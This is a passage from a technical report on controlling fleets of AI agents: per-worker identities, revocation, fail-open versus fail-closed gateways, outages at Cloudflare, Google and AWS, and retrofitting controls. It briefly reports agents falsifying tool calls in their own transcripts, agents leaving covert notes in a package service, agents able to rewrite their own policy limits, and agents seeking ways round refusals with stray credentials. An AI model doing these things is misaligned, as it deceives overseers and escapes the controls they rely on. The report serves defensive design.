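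With one grant for the whole request, the company can't use this procedure to stop worker `7f41c09e` alone. If each task had its own grant, the company could end that worker's epoch and leave the other 399 running. But the ledger would then have to register 40 new grants a minute, and every message and scheduled job would have to name the right one.

Some outside services, such as an email provider, may not be able to install a fence. The company can send every call to them through its own gateway and install the fence there. Khan's gate could serve as this gateway if it also checked epochs. The gateway could refuse a new email, but it couldn't recall one that the provider had already accepted for later delivery. If the provider can't show which emails it still holds, the company may not be able to rule out further deliveries.

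### What a stop can't undo

Stopping the work cannot unsend an email, reverse a payment or take back information that someone has already read. In the example, the two packages that the registry accepted are still in the registry after the result changes to "stopped", and other teams may have installed them.

Some effects may appear later. Zhu and Wang count an action as done when the service accepts it and needs no further permission. A bank that accepts a payment at 14:05:02 might not move the money until the next morning. The result can still be "stopped", because the bank accepted the payment before its fence.

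An action with several stages can stop halfway. For example, a company may authorise a card payment and collect the money later. If a person approves the authorisation but rejects the collection, Khan's gate blocks the collection but leaves the authorisation in place, so releasing the customer's money requires a new action.

The same is true of refunding a payment, withdrawing a package or sending a correction. Each needs someone with current authority, because the fences reject anything under the old epoch. The receipts list what each service accepted before its fence, but someone still has to decide which actions to reverse and whether reversing them would do more harm.

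## What happens when the control plane itself fails?

The company in the example can stop its 400 workers only while its own control systems are running. Suppose the decision point stops responding at 14:00. The gateways receive 80 calls a second and can't check whether the workers are allowed to make them. The gateways can refuse every call (failing closed), which halts the fleet within seconds. Or they can allow every call (failing open), which keeps the fleet working but leaves the company unable to withdraw any worker's access.

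### Refuse or allow?

Tallam's five-plane design fails closed. An action goes ahead only if the central decision permits it and every relevant control on the network, identity system, machine and data enforces that decision. This is safe, but a failure in any one of the five can halt work. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, all five work at once 99.5% of the time. That means nearly 44 hours of refusals a year, compared with about nine for a single component.

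Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had an outage of this kind in 2025. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) explains that an internal data store called Workers KV lost its central copy for 2 hours and 28 minutes. Cloudflare had designed Access, its login service, to refuse people when it couldn't fetch a policy or a user's identity, so every identity-based login failed. Programs that logged in with service tokens or mutual TLS were unaffected.

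The outage also disabled tools that people need in an emergency. Some engineers' remote sessions failed to save their command logs, and an emergency override for disconnecting Cloudflare's device software stopped working because it relied on the same store. A fleet's stop command should therefore not depend on systems whose failure might be a reason to use it.

Failing open also has risks. During the outage, Cloudflare's staff switched off some calls to Turnstile, a test that distinguishes people from bots, so that visitors could proceed. While those calls were off, an attacker could have used a valid Turnstile token more than once. Single-use permissions for agents would have the same weakness. A compromised agent could also flood the decision point with requests until the gateway began to allow everything.

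A gateway can instead use the last information it had. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, which describes repairs that the company finished in 2026, calls this "fail stale". Where no old configuration is available, Cloudflare's teams have decided case by case whether to fail open or closed. For permissions, failing stale means reusing stored decisions, including any that the company has since withdrawn. The company in the example could set a different rule for each kind of action:

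| Action | While the decision point is down | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Read code | Reuse a stored permission up to ten minutes old | A worker that has lost access may read for ten more minutes |
| Change the worker's own copy of the code | Reuse a stored permission until the task's grant expires | Somebody may have to discard the changes |
| Publish a package | Refuse | Releases wait |
| Make a payment | Refuse | Some payments are late |
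| Stop a worker | Allow, by a separate route | Somebody could stop legitimate work |

### How long can a fleet run without its issuer?

A failure of the token server takes longer to affect the fleet, because workers still have their credentials. A worker that renews halfway through a credential's lifetime always has at least half of that lifetime left. Every worker can therefore continue for at least 30 minutes if credentials last an hour, but some lose access after two and a half minutes if credentials last only five.

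To survive an outage of length T without any worker losing access, the lifetime L must satisfy

L ≥ 2T.

If the company relies on expiry to withdraw access, L is also its exposure window, so that window has to be twice as long as the outage the company wants to survive. To survive Cloudflare's outage, it would need credentials that last nearly five hours.

Fast revocation therefore requires a more reliable issuer. In 30 minutes, an engineer may be able to answer an alert and switch to a standby server. Two and a half minutes is too short for that, so the switch has to be automatic. The access-gateway vendor hoop.dev still calls five minutes a reasonable default. Renewing a five-minute credential every 75 seconds gives workers a little more time, always at least 3 minutes and 45 seconds, but doubles the number of requests.

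SPIRE has a setting for how much downtime certificates should survive. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*, it must be at least 24 hours if used. A certificate must last longer than a day to survive a day's outage, so this setting doesn't suit a fleet that relies on five-minute credentials.

Longer credential lifetimes also don't help workers that haven't started. Each worker in the example runs for ten minutes, and its replacement can't get a first credential while the token server is down. Half the fleet is gone five minutes into the outage and all of it after ten, even if every credential lasts an hour. Defakto offers an optional cache of certificates that a group of machines can reuse when the issuing server is unreachable. New workers could use it if they share an identity, but not if each needs its own, because the cache can't hold a certificate for an instance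 that didn't exist before the outage.

With Deochake's heartbeats, workers depend on their orchestrator instead. If the orchestrator crashes, its workers lose access just as they would if the company had stopped them. Lost heartbeats also cause more wrongly refused calls when the maximum heartbeat age is shorter. In a simulation with 10% of heartbeats lost, cutting that age from 30 seconds to 10 raised the share of wrongly refused calls from 0.15% to 1.11%.

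### When the whole fleet renews at once

If the 400 workers use five-minute credentials, every credential will expire during an outage longer than five minutes. If every worker then requests a new one once a second, the token server receives 400 requests a second, 150 times its usual load. Some workers will give up waiting and send another request. The server then spends time on requests that no worker is waiting for, and the queue can grow faster than the server can clear it.

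AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes how this happened to a system that manages physical servers. The system holds a lease on each server and has to renew it every few minutes. On October 19 and 20, 2025, a database failure prevented renewals for more than two and a half hours, and leases gradually expired. When the database returned at 2:25 a.m., the system tried to restore all the expired leases. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, which added more attempts to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

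AWS had no established procedure for recovering from the failure. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting selected parts of the system, which cleared their queues. By 5:28, about three hours after the database recovered, every server had a lease. Virtual machines that were already running had kept working, but customers hadn't been able to start new ones.

Expired credentials prolonged the disruption to Redshift, AWS's data warehouse. Redshift automatically tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but no replacement could start. AWS restored the last affected cluster more than 25 hours after the database had recovered. An orchestrator should leave workers without credentials waiting, because treating them as crashed and starting new ones could cause the same problem.

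The usual remedy is a random delay that grows after each failure. A worker might wait up to one second before its second attempt, then up to two, four and eight. If the 400 requests spread evenly over a minute, the server receives fewer than seven a second. The server should also vary the new credentials' lifetimes slightly, because workers that renew together would otherwise renew together again two and a half minutes later. For a larger fleet, the orchestrator can restart workers in small groups and wait for each group to get its credentials before restarting the next.

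### The Google Cloud outage

Google Cloud also failed on June 12, 2025. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's official report, which traces the outage to Service Control, the system that checks policies and usage limits for each request to Google's services. Hartman and Desai trace Cloudflare's outage that day to a failure at a cloud provider they don't name. Cloudflare's problems began about seven minutes after Google's.

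On May 29, Google added a new check to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, so the rollout never tested it. At about 10:45 Pacific time on June 12, somebody added a policy with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

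Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. They had the new code's off switch ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In one large region, the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read from, because Google hadn't built in random delays. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Each region had its own copy of Service Control and its own database, but this didn't contain the failure because every copy received the same bad policy almost at once. Google had released the code in stages, but not the data that changed its behavior. It now plans to release such data gradually, so there is time to detect problems, and to keep new features off by default.

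Google also plans to make checks fail open, so that Service Control can still serve requests when a check breaks. Some customers may use more than their share when a usage limit fails open, but a permission check that fails open can let a stopped agent start again.

Cloudflare had two further outages. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces one of them to a change in a database's permissions. The outages prompted Cloudflare to build Snapstone, a tool that releases configuration changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates the copy for free customers first.

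A company could treat its agents' policies the same way. It would apply a new Cedar rule to ten workers, then 100, then all 400, and restore the old rule if refusals suddenly rose. An unexpected fall in refusals can be just as serious, since it may mean the new rule permits too much. Restoring the old rule also mustn't bring back access the company has since withdrawn, so revocations need a separate record.

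Staged rollout conflicts with fast revocation, because a revocation has to reach every service at once. The company can roll out policy changes in stages and send revocations immediately by a separate route, in a fixed format that can only remove access. A faulty revocation could still halt the fleet, for instance if a blank field matched every worker. Gateways should reject incomplete entries, and a stop for the whole fleet should be a separate, explicit command. AWS is adding a comparable safeguard, a limit on how much capacity one of its load balancers can remove after failed health checks.

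Controls around AI models carry the same risk. Google Cloud (2026) reports that a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all its Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours in February 2026. Engineers reversed the change and added capacity.

### Who controls the keys and policies?

Whoever controls the token server's signing key can create a token for any worker, in any engineer's name, that the services can't distinguish from a genuine one. Someone who can edit the policies doesn't need the key, because they can add a rule that permits whatever an existing worker asks to do. He and Yu acknowledge that their system's guarantees fail if the token issuer or policy administrator is compromised.

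Revoking individual tokens doesn't stop a thief who has the signing key and can make more. The company has to replace the key at all 12 services and issue new credentials to all 400 workers, which causes another surge. It can prepare by giving the services a second public key.

Secure hardware makes the signing key harder to steal, but an attacker who takes over the token server can still request signatures. The hardware should therefore record each signature where the token server can't alter the record. The company can then compare these records with its register to find tokens for workers that no orchestrator started.

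Separate administrators limit what one person or stolen account can do. One team can run the token server, another can write policies, and a third can keep the logs. This works only if the systems are separate too. He and Yu point out that roles running in the same process are all exposed if an attacker takes over that process.

For the most powerful changes, the company can require a second person to approve what the first proposes before the software applies it. This makes mistakes and abuse less likely, but a second person may not be available at three in the morning. It therefore makes sense to require this approval for widening access or changing a key, but to let one person narrow access or stop agents alone.

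The company also needs emergency access, which engineers call "break glass" access, for when its normal login system is down. Cloudflare secures its own systems with its own products, so a failure in those products can lock out the people who have to repair them. Its earlier emergency routes served only a few people and tools. Cloudflare has since built backup routes for 18 important services, and more than 200 staff practised using them on April 7, 2026. Wider emergency access gives an attacker more accounts to steal, so each use should raise an alert and the access should expire quickly.

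### When agents maintain the control plane

An agent must not be able to change the policies, keys or logs that govern it. Otherwise it could give itself new rights or hide what it had done. Agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified some tool calls in their own transcripts, so a company should keep its main record of agent activity where agents can add entries but not edit or delete them.

One wrong setting can break this rule for a whole fleet. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* describes a list, `admin_ids`, that gives administrator rights over the server to any program whose SPIFFE ID is on it. If all 400 workers share one SPIFFE ID and somebody adds it to the list, every worker becomes an administrator of the system that issues its identity.

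Indirect routes are harder to close. The ceiling for `refactor-worker` lets it change any code except payroll. If the gateway's code and the Cedar rules are in the same repository, a worker could rewrite its own limits as part of an ordinary task. Even if a `forbid` rule protects the folders that hold them, a worker might change the build system or a package that the token server uses.

Keeping agents away from all infrastructure would avoid this, but companies increasingly use them there. At Cloudflare, AI agents take part in every stage of software development, from design review to deployment and incident analysis. Agents can still propose changes to the control plane if two people approve each change and a separate build system that no agent can modify deploys it. Such changes are rare enough for people to read, unlike the fleet's ordinary tool calls. The agents that prepare them should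 also get their own permissions from a different control plane, so that a bad change can't expand the permissions of the agent that wrote it.

### One control plane or several?

With one control plane, the company has a single set of policies, a complete list of workers and one place to stop them. It can also enforce shared limits. He and Yu require one coordinated owner for each set of permissions, because two separate stores could each allow the same single-use permission to be used, even if both keep perfect records.

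But one failure can halt the fleet, and anyone who steals the key can control it. The company could instead divide the fleet into four cells of 100 workers and give each cell its own token server, key and decision point. A failure in one cell then stops only 100 workers. Someone who steals a cell's key can control only that cell's 100 workers, if services accept each key only for workers in its own cell.

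Using separate cells makes other work harder. A stop command has to reach all four cells, and each has to confirm it. A shared budget of 4,000 builds has to be split into four budgets of 1,000 or tracked in a common ledger, which can fail. Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. The company had used two storage providers but had trouble keeping their data consistent. Early in 2025 it moved to one provider as a temporary measure, knowing this was riskier. The June outage came before it had finished building its own replacement storage.

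Cells may also be less independent than they look. During AWS's outage in Virginia, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries with one kind of login, because a defect made the software depend on a service in Virginia. In October 2026, one of the three zones in Google Cloud's London region lost power. The other two also had problems, partly because regional control systems relied on components in the failed zone and partly because so much work moved to them at once. Operators can find such dependencies by deliberately switching off one cell and checking whether the others keep working.

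For the 400 workers, one control plane with an automatic standby is probably enough. The load is small, and a complete register and a single stop command matter more than limiting a failure to 100 workers. Cells become more attractive in a fleet of 30,000, where one bad policy could interrupt far more work. Each cell could have its own token servers and decision points, with a central ledger used only for shared limits and grants. The command to stop everything should go directly to every cell, so that it still works if the ledger fails.

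## Why is it harder to add these controls later than to build them in?

Suppose the 400 coding agents have shared the `build-agents` key for a year, and the company now wants to give each one its own identity and a narrow grant, and to be able to stop any one of them. This retrofit takes all the work of equipping a new fleet, plus the work of finding and replacing everything that depends on the old key. The second part is larger than it looks, for several reasons.

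### What the old logs leave out

The company first has to find out who uses the shared key, and its logs are little help because every entry lists the same account, `build-agents`. The company can change the harness to include the worker's name in every call, but that won't identify who made the past year's calls, and any program that uses the key without the harness will still appear as `build-agents`. A new fleet can log the worker's name from the first call by adding one field to each log entry.

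When the company withdraws the shared key, forgotten programs that still use it will fail. An engineer may have put the key in a script that copies test results every night, or in a report that the finance team runs each quarter. If the company monitors use of the key before withdrawing it, the nightly script will show up within a day, though somebody still has to recognise it. A job that runs every 90 days has only a one-in-three chance of running during 30 days of monitoring. Monitoring for 90 days would catch the report, but the shared key would stay in use for two more months.

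The company might then give each program the permissions it has been seen to use, but these will include some it doesn't need. The agent that renames functions may have read the payroll code because searching every folder was quicker than searching one. The logs can also include misuse. OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes in the package service since May, so permissions copied from June's logs might have let them continue. And the logs can omit permissions that agents seldom need. If no release failed during the 30 days, no agent withdrew a package, so the new permissions won't let agents withdraw one when a release does fail.

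Old access records are still useful, because a program that hasn't called a service in a year probably doesn't need it. The designers of a new fleet have no records and have to guess which permissions its agents need. But because nobody relies on broad permissions yet, they can start with narrow ones and widen them when a task fails.

### Every hop and every route

Every system that handles a request has to pass on the worker's identity, because if one drops it, no later system receives it. Suppose a worker asks the build system to run some tests, and the build system fetches a package from the registry. The worker now presents its own token to the build system, but the build system has always called the registry with its own account, so the registry still can't identify the worker behind the call. To fix this, one team has to make the build system exchange the worker's token for a new one,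 and another has to make the registry check the new token. If the request passes through a queue, the message format also needs a field for the worker and its grant.

This gap exists in widely used software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to a server that offers tools, and the server often has to call another service, such as Salesforce or GitHub, to do the work. South noted in October 2025 that the protocol hadn't fully standardised how the server should identify itself on that second call, so many developers wrote their own code for it. Systems also have to pass on restrictions along with identities. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a rule that a report may go only to an approved recipient has to bind every delegated agent and every tool that could release the report.

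A gateway has a similar weakness, because a single unguarded route is enough to bypass it. If the company puts a gateway in front of all 12 services but the test database is still reachable at its old address, a worker with the old key can connect to it directly. Checks inside an agent framework also miss some routes. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that intercept a browser's requests or confine a tool server's process. These systems cover routes that a check on the agent's tool calls may miss.

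In a new fleet, the company can put the workers on a network where they can reach only the gateway, and nothing breaks because nothing is running yet. Applying the same rule to the year-old fleet cuts off every program that relies on a direct route, including the ones nobody remembers.

### Jobs from before the change

Work already waiting may depend on the old arrangement. A service can recognise an outdated approval by its epoch, as in Shajari's example of a trading order still queued when the agent's limit shrinks.

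Messages that the example fleet queued before its retrofit have no epoch to compare. The company can refuse all of them and lose legitimate work, or accept all of them, including any from an agent it meant to stop. If no message waits more than an hour, the company can let the queue empty first. Scheduled jobs are harder to handle, because a job may have the old key in its settings and not run until the end of the quarter. Backups and machine images can hold the old key for years. A program restored from one of them will fail if the company has withdrawn the key, and will bypass the new controls if it hasn't.

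### Waiting for the twelfth service

The company can delete the old key only when all 12 services accept the new identities. Suppose each service has a probability p of being ready on the planned date, and the teams' delays are independent. The probability that all of them are ready is

p¹².

If each of the twelve teams is 95% likely to be on time (p = 0.95), the chance that all of them are on time is 54%. At 90% each, the chance falls to 28%. For the company to be 95% sure of the date, each team would need to be about 99.6% likely to be on time.

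Real delays are seldom independent. If all 12 teams are waiting for the same software library, they will tend to be ready or late together, which raises the chance that all are ready. If each team has a 95% chance of being ready, the chance that all 12 are ready can be anything from 40% to 95%, depending on how the delays are related.

The calculation also makes the retrofit look worse than it is, because each service can refuse the old key as soon as it accepts the new identities. Once 11 services refuse it, the key opens only one, which removes most of the danger unless that one is the package registry or something equally sensitive. In a new fleet, a service that isn't ready delays only the agents that need it, and no old key has to stay valid in the meantime.

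### How MCP added authorisation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a useful test case because its designers left these controls out at first. According to its *Overview* (2024), the core specification released in November 2024 had no authentication or authorisation, though clients and servers could agree on their own methods.

In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol (2025) gained an optional authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. Existing servers could ignore it, but any server that adopted it had to reject calls without a valid token and give clients a way to log in. Because clients couldn't know every server in advance, the framework also recommended dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with a login server it hasn't used before. Servers that ran on the user's own computer and exchanged messages directly with the client were to take their credentials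 from the environment instead, such as a key stored in a setting.

The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) added requirements for servers that supported authorisation. Each had to publish a document naming the login server that issues its tokens, and to refuse any token that wasn't issued specifically for it. A server could no longer pass a client's token on to another service, so developers who had done this had to obtain a separate token for the second call. Clients had to name the server they wanted to reach in each token request.

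The November revision of the Model Context Protocol mostly added options. It introduced a second way to register clients, the client ID metadata document, in which a client uses a web address as its ID and publishes a description of itself there (Model Context Protocol changelog, 2025). It also let clients request further permissions as they needed them, and a header that the June revision had required servers to send became optional. Authorisation as a whole remained optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025).

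The revision of July 28, 2026 was the most disruptive, mainly because it removed sessions, which let a server keep information about a client from one call to the next. A server that relied on sessions has to be rewritten to receive that information with each call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate announcement included a warning of breaking changes and gave developers ten weeks to test it. By contrast, the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists most of the authorisation changes as minor. Clients must check which login server sent a response, if the response identifies one, and mustn't reuse one login server's credentials with another.

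The July revision also deprecated dynamic client registration, 16 months after the protocol first recommended it. South had criticised the method in 2025 because an open registration point fills a login server with anonymous clients. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found dynamic registration on 1,118 of the 2,428 remote servers that used OAuth (46%). It still works, and the new deprecation policy requires the maintainers to wait at least twelve months before removing it.

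One smaller change affects anyone who needs to stop an agent. Servers no longer offer a command that lists running tasks, because without sessions the maintainers found no safe way to limit the list to the client that requested it. A client can still cancel a task, but only if it has kept the task's identifier.

This history supports only part of the claim that late controls are harder. Adding authorisation broke little, because it was optional and servers that did nothing kept working. But adoption was slow and uneven. Stack Overflow (2026) reported in January that more developers had implemented the June 2025 revision than the November one. In September 2026, WorkOS (2026) wrote that two of the June 2025 requirements were "still widely omitted": naming the target server and checking that a token was meant for it. WorkOS sells identity services and gave no count. Ganesan's finding that 53%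 of open-source servers rely on static keys or personal tokens is consistent with slow adoption, but some of those servers may run on users' own computers, where the specification says to use credentials from the environment.

Designing authorisation in from the start might not have avoided the rework, because the designers could have chosen dynamic registration in 2024 and still had to replace it.

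### Google's BeyondCorp

Google's BeyondCorp project is a longer test, though it covers employees' devices rather than agents. Google's internal network used to give any device on it direct access to company servers. Under BeyondCorp, access depends on who the user is and what state the device is in, wherever they connect from. *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017) says the project began in 2010. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that thirteen years later, staff were still moving the last uses off the company's virtual private network (VPN), an older form of remote access.

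*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google took years to introduce a network login that used a certificate on each device, and several more before data about a device's condition could decide which network it joined. Once Google's browser-based applications worked through a new gateway, an automatic process moved more than half of all devices within a year. The last 20% of the migration then took "disproportionate effort", according to Gonçalves and colleagues.

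Google built the new, restricted network in its final form and moved devices to it a few at a time, because tightening the old network one server at a time would have been harder to coordinate. To find out what would break, engineers sampled traffic on the company's network and put a simulator on users' devices. The simulator recorded every connection the new network would block, but let it through. In a second mode, it blocked those connections, and users could turn that mode off if their work stopped. Google automatically moved devices that had no forbidden traffic.

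*BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes several of the difficulties from the example occurring in practice. The simulation revealed services that staff had supposedly shut down but that were still running "with no clear purpose". Building a list of devices required combining more than 15 sources of data, which often had no identifier in common. One system identified a laptop by its asset number, another by its disk's serial number, and a third by its certificate's fingerprint. Some applications couldn't present a certificate.

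New dependencies also formed while the engineers were removing old ones. Devices still on the old network could start using software that was incompatible with the new one, and every new device began on the old network. Google eventually put devices on the new network unless their users had an exception.

Exceptions were also hard to manage. Osborn and colleagues described a system in which each one had an owner and an expiry date. Yet Gonçalves and colleagues report that direct access to printers, remote logins between computers, and an emergency chat service lasted much longer than planned, and that it was often hard to find one executive responsible for them. Management support had faded after the early success. Google also switched off the analysis that showed what the remaining users needed, and the number of those users grew. A company retrofitting its agents could similarly end up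 with most of the fleet on new identities and a few important jobs still using the old key.

The accounts also contain evidence that a retrofit can go well. BeyondCorp's share of the issues that reached Google's support staff fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and Peck and colleagues roughly estimate that easier remote work was worth more than the project cost. In the closest thing to a comparison between old and new systems, Osborn and colleagues found phones easier to include than other devices, because almost all their traffic already used HTTP and few relied on older protocols.

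Google employees wrote all of these accounts, and Google sells a version of BeyondCorp. Google also had unusual advantages, since it already preferred browser-based applications. The 13-year figure can't predict how long a fleet with 12 services would take, because BeyondCorp had to cover a very large workforce and many kinds of software. The published accounts don't cover stored jobs that hold old credentials, so the evidence for that difficulty comes from reasoning and small tests such as Shajari's.

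### What two laboratories paused in 2026

Strengthening controls can also mean stopping work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and reassigned about 150 engineers.

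These measures covered security broadly, so they aren't a measure of what retrofitting identities alone would cost. But they show that when a company no longer trusts its controls, it may have to stop valuable work while it repairs them, whatever the repair costs. The 400-agent example leaves out that lost work.

### The case for waiting

Engineers have added identity to old software without rewriting it. A service mesh places a small program, called a proxy, beside each service or on each machine. The proxies carry the traffic between services, present certificates on their behalf and encrypt the connections. Istio, a widely used mesh, can accept both the new connections and the old, unidentified kind during the changeover, so the 12 teams don't have to switch on the same day. Google similarly used a proxy on the user's computer to present certificates for simple command-line programs that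 couldn't do it themselves.

In the example fleet, a mesh would identify the 12 services to one another. It would do less for the agents, because workers that share a service account may still share a name. A proxy also can't tell which incoming request led to which outgoing call, so the build system would still need new code to pass on the names of the worker and the engineer.

Building these controls early also risks relying on standards that later change. A developer who followed MCP's March 2025 advice and built dynamic registration now has to plan its replacement, while one who waited until August 2026 could go straight to the newer method. Standards for agents' identities are still changing too. A company can limit this risk by keeping tokens and registration behind one gateway or library, so that a change of standard affects only that component.

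Small teams may never need most of these controls. Suppose one engineer runs five agents on a single repository and can stop them all by closing a laptop. Let E be the cost of building the controls now, L the cost of adding them later, p the probability that the fleet will grow enough to need them, and H the expected losses that the controls would prevent in the meantime. Building now is cheaper if

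E < pL + H.

If the controls would take ten days now and 60 days later, and H is close to zero, building now is worthwhile only if the chance of needing them is above one in six. Any rework caused by changing standards strengthens the case for waiting. But H grows quickly once the agents can spend money or reach customers' data, and it can then outweigh the other terms even in a small team.

Many of the people who urge companies to adopt these controls early sell them. South's white paper acknowledges WorkOS for supporting its completion with the author's time, and several designs for agent identity come from employees of companies that sell identity or security products. Their technical arguments may be right, but their estimates of urgency need independent support. Neither MCP nor BeyondCorp offers a direct comparison of two similar fleets, one with the controls from the start and one without.

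### Which parts are expensive to add late?

How hard a control is to add later depends mostly on how many things have to change together. A component behind a single gateway is easy to replace at any time, but anything that every service, message or stored job has to include gets harder to add as the fleet grows.

| Control | Cost of adding it late | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials in place of a shared key | High | Somebody has to find and change every program that uses the key |
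| The worker's and the person's names at every hop | High | Every service and message format along the way has to change |
| A single guarded route to each service | High | Programs that use other routes stop working |
| A grant and epoch in stored jobs | Low for short queues, high for schedules and backups | Short queues soon empty, but old schedules and backups remain |
| A log of which worker acted | Low from now on | Nobody can recover the missing names for earlier calls |
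| Certificates that identify the services | Fairly low with a mesh | The proxies handle them without new application code |
| A new policy language or decision point | Low behind a gateway | Only the gateway's connection to it has to change |
| Shorter token lifetimes | Low if programs already renew their tokens | Mostly a change of settings and some extra load |

Some of the controls that are hard to add later don't take much work to set up early. A small team could give each agent program its own account, include a field for the worker and task in every log entry and message, and use a network rule to send all calls through one place. These steps would remove much of the later work, and the team could take them without buying an identity product or choosing a final token format.

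## In what order should the controls be built or added?

The second agent is a good deadline for the first controls, because from then on a shared account no longer shows which agent acted.

### Before the second agent runs

Five controls are worth having by then, even in a team with no security staff.

Each instance needs its own identifier, and every log line needs to include it. The script that starts an agent can generate a random identifier, add it to a list with the task and the program's version, and pass it to the harness, which attaches it to each call. This is enough to investigate ordinary accidents, but it doesn't prove identity, because an agent that can change its harness can send a different identifier.

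Agents shouldn't share long-lived keys. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs. Coding agents read these files. If an outside service offers only a permanent key, the team can keep the key in a proxy that makes the calls, so no agent holds it.

The same proxy can be the only route for outside effects, meaning changes to anything beyond the agent's own workspace. At first it only needs to forward and log calls. The team can later add a rule, a spending limit or a stop control there without changing the agents, provided a network rule blocks all other routes.

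Every agent also needs an owner who can explain what it is for and has the authority to stop it. At a US government technology event in October 2026, Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal said that employees in this role "need to have a kill switch", according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. A team is a safer owner than one person, because people leave. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* says that poor record-keeping results in identities that outlive their agents and dormant credentials that an attacker can use.

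Finally, the team should test stopping an agent at least once. The stop command may need a permission that nobody on duty has, or it may end the agent's process but leave a scheduled job behind. For a first test that takes only minutes, the team can start an agent, have it schedule a harmless job for five minutes later, stop the agent, and see whether the job runs.

Most other controls can wait until the fleet has a particular need for them:

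- Certificates based on attestation become worthwhile when agents run on many machines.
- Separate grants for each task become necessary when agents do different jobs or read text from strangers.
- A policy language helps once several teams write rules.
- Use limits and heartbeats matter when agents can do serious damage before a short-lived token expires.

An agent that can make payments or read customers' records is an exception. It should have a narrow grant and an approval rule before its first run, even if it is the company's only agent.

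### Moving a running fleet off a shared key

The 400 coding agents that have shared the `build-agents` key for a year need a different plan. The company should first check that it can disable the key everywhere and kill every agent process, because this crude method will be its only way to stop an agent for much of the migration. It can then migrate in seven steps, with no calls deliberately blocked until the fifth.

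| Step | Failure it exposes | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the agents and keys | Agents without owners, and forgotten copies of the key | Nothing has changed yet |
| 2. Send calls through a gateway that only records | Programs that use other routes, or a gateway too slow for the load | Point the harness back at the services' old addresses |
| 3. Issue individual identities beside the old key | Services that reject the new tokens or lose the worker's name | Stop sending the new tokens |
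| 4. Compare proposed permissions with actual calls | Rules that would block legitimate work, and rights that nobody uses | Edit the draft rules |
| 5. Enforce the rules on low-risk services | Agents that crash, loop or look for a way round a refusal | Return that service to recording only |
| 6. Disable the old key for a short time | Programs that the first five steps missed | Enable the key again |
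| 7. Delete the old key | Rare jobs, backups and machine images that still contain it | Give the program its own narrow credential |

The company may have no central record of its agents. Pankit Desai, co-founder of the security company Sequretek, explains in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents* that a developer can create, change or delete an agent inside an application without involving the central identity system. The company therefore has to search code repositories, build settings, cloud accounts and the orchestrator's records. It should list each key by its fingerprint so the inventory doesn't become another copy of the keys.

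In step 2, the company compares the gateway's log with the services' own logs. If the services recorded 288,000 calls in an hour and the gateway recorded 279,000, 9,000 calls bypassed the gateway. At this stage, the gateway should let calls through if it breaks, because it isn't protecting anything yet. The company has to remember to change that setting for risky actions when enforcement begins.

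In step 3, the harness sends both credentials. Each service tries the new token first, falls back on the old key if the token fails, and logs the fallback. The fleet is no safer yet, since every agent can still use the old key. But a service that has logged no fallbacks for several weeks is probably ready to stop accepting the old key.

Step 4 can produce more mismatches than people can read. If the draft rules would refuse 0.5% of the fleet's calls, the gateway will report 1,440 mismatches an hour. Software can group them by program, service and operation, but somebody has to decide for each group whether the rule is too narrow or the agent is doing something it shouldn't. AWS warns against widening permissions after each access error without investigating, because the agent's rights then grow steadily and no single review catches it.

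The comparison also can't show how agents will react to a refusal, because every call still goes through. NIST warns that agents may try several paths to a goal and use stray credentials they find on the way. Enforcement should therefore begin where a mistake does little harm. In the example, the test database could come first, because the company can restore it, and the package registry could come near the end.

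This order leaves the most dangerous service open the longest. In the meantime, the company can reduce the risk by removing from the shared key any right that no program has used for a year. If the company has to return a service to recording only, that exception should expire after a day or so, or it may become permanent.

Engineers call step 6 a scream test, because they switch something off and wait for complaints. A short test catches only the programs that run during it. A job that runs once a day at an unknown time has about a 1% chance of starting during a 15-minute test. The company might first disable the key for 15 minutes with all 12 teams present, and later for a whole day. It can ask owners to run their monthly and quarterly jobs by hand while the key is off. Each test has to last longer than services store their access decisions, or a service may keep accepting the key without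 checking it again.

After step 7, the services should still recognise the deleted key's fingerprint and raise an alert when a caller presents that key, because the caller is either a forgotten program or someone who stole it.

If somebody has already stolen the key, the company can't follow this order. It has to revoke the key at once, then repair the programs that break as a result.

### Ten agents, several hundred and tens of thousands

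At the example's pace, with one call every five seconds and workers that last ten minutes, the load grows in proportion to the fleet:

| | 10 agents | 400 agents | 30,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls an hour | 7,200 | 288,000 | 21.6 million |
| New workers a minute | 1 | 40 | 3,000 |
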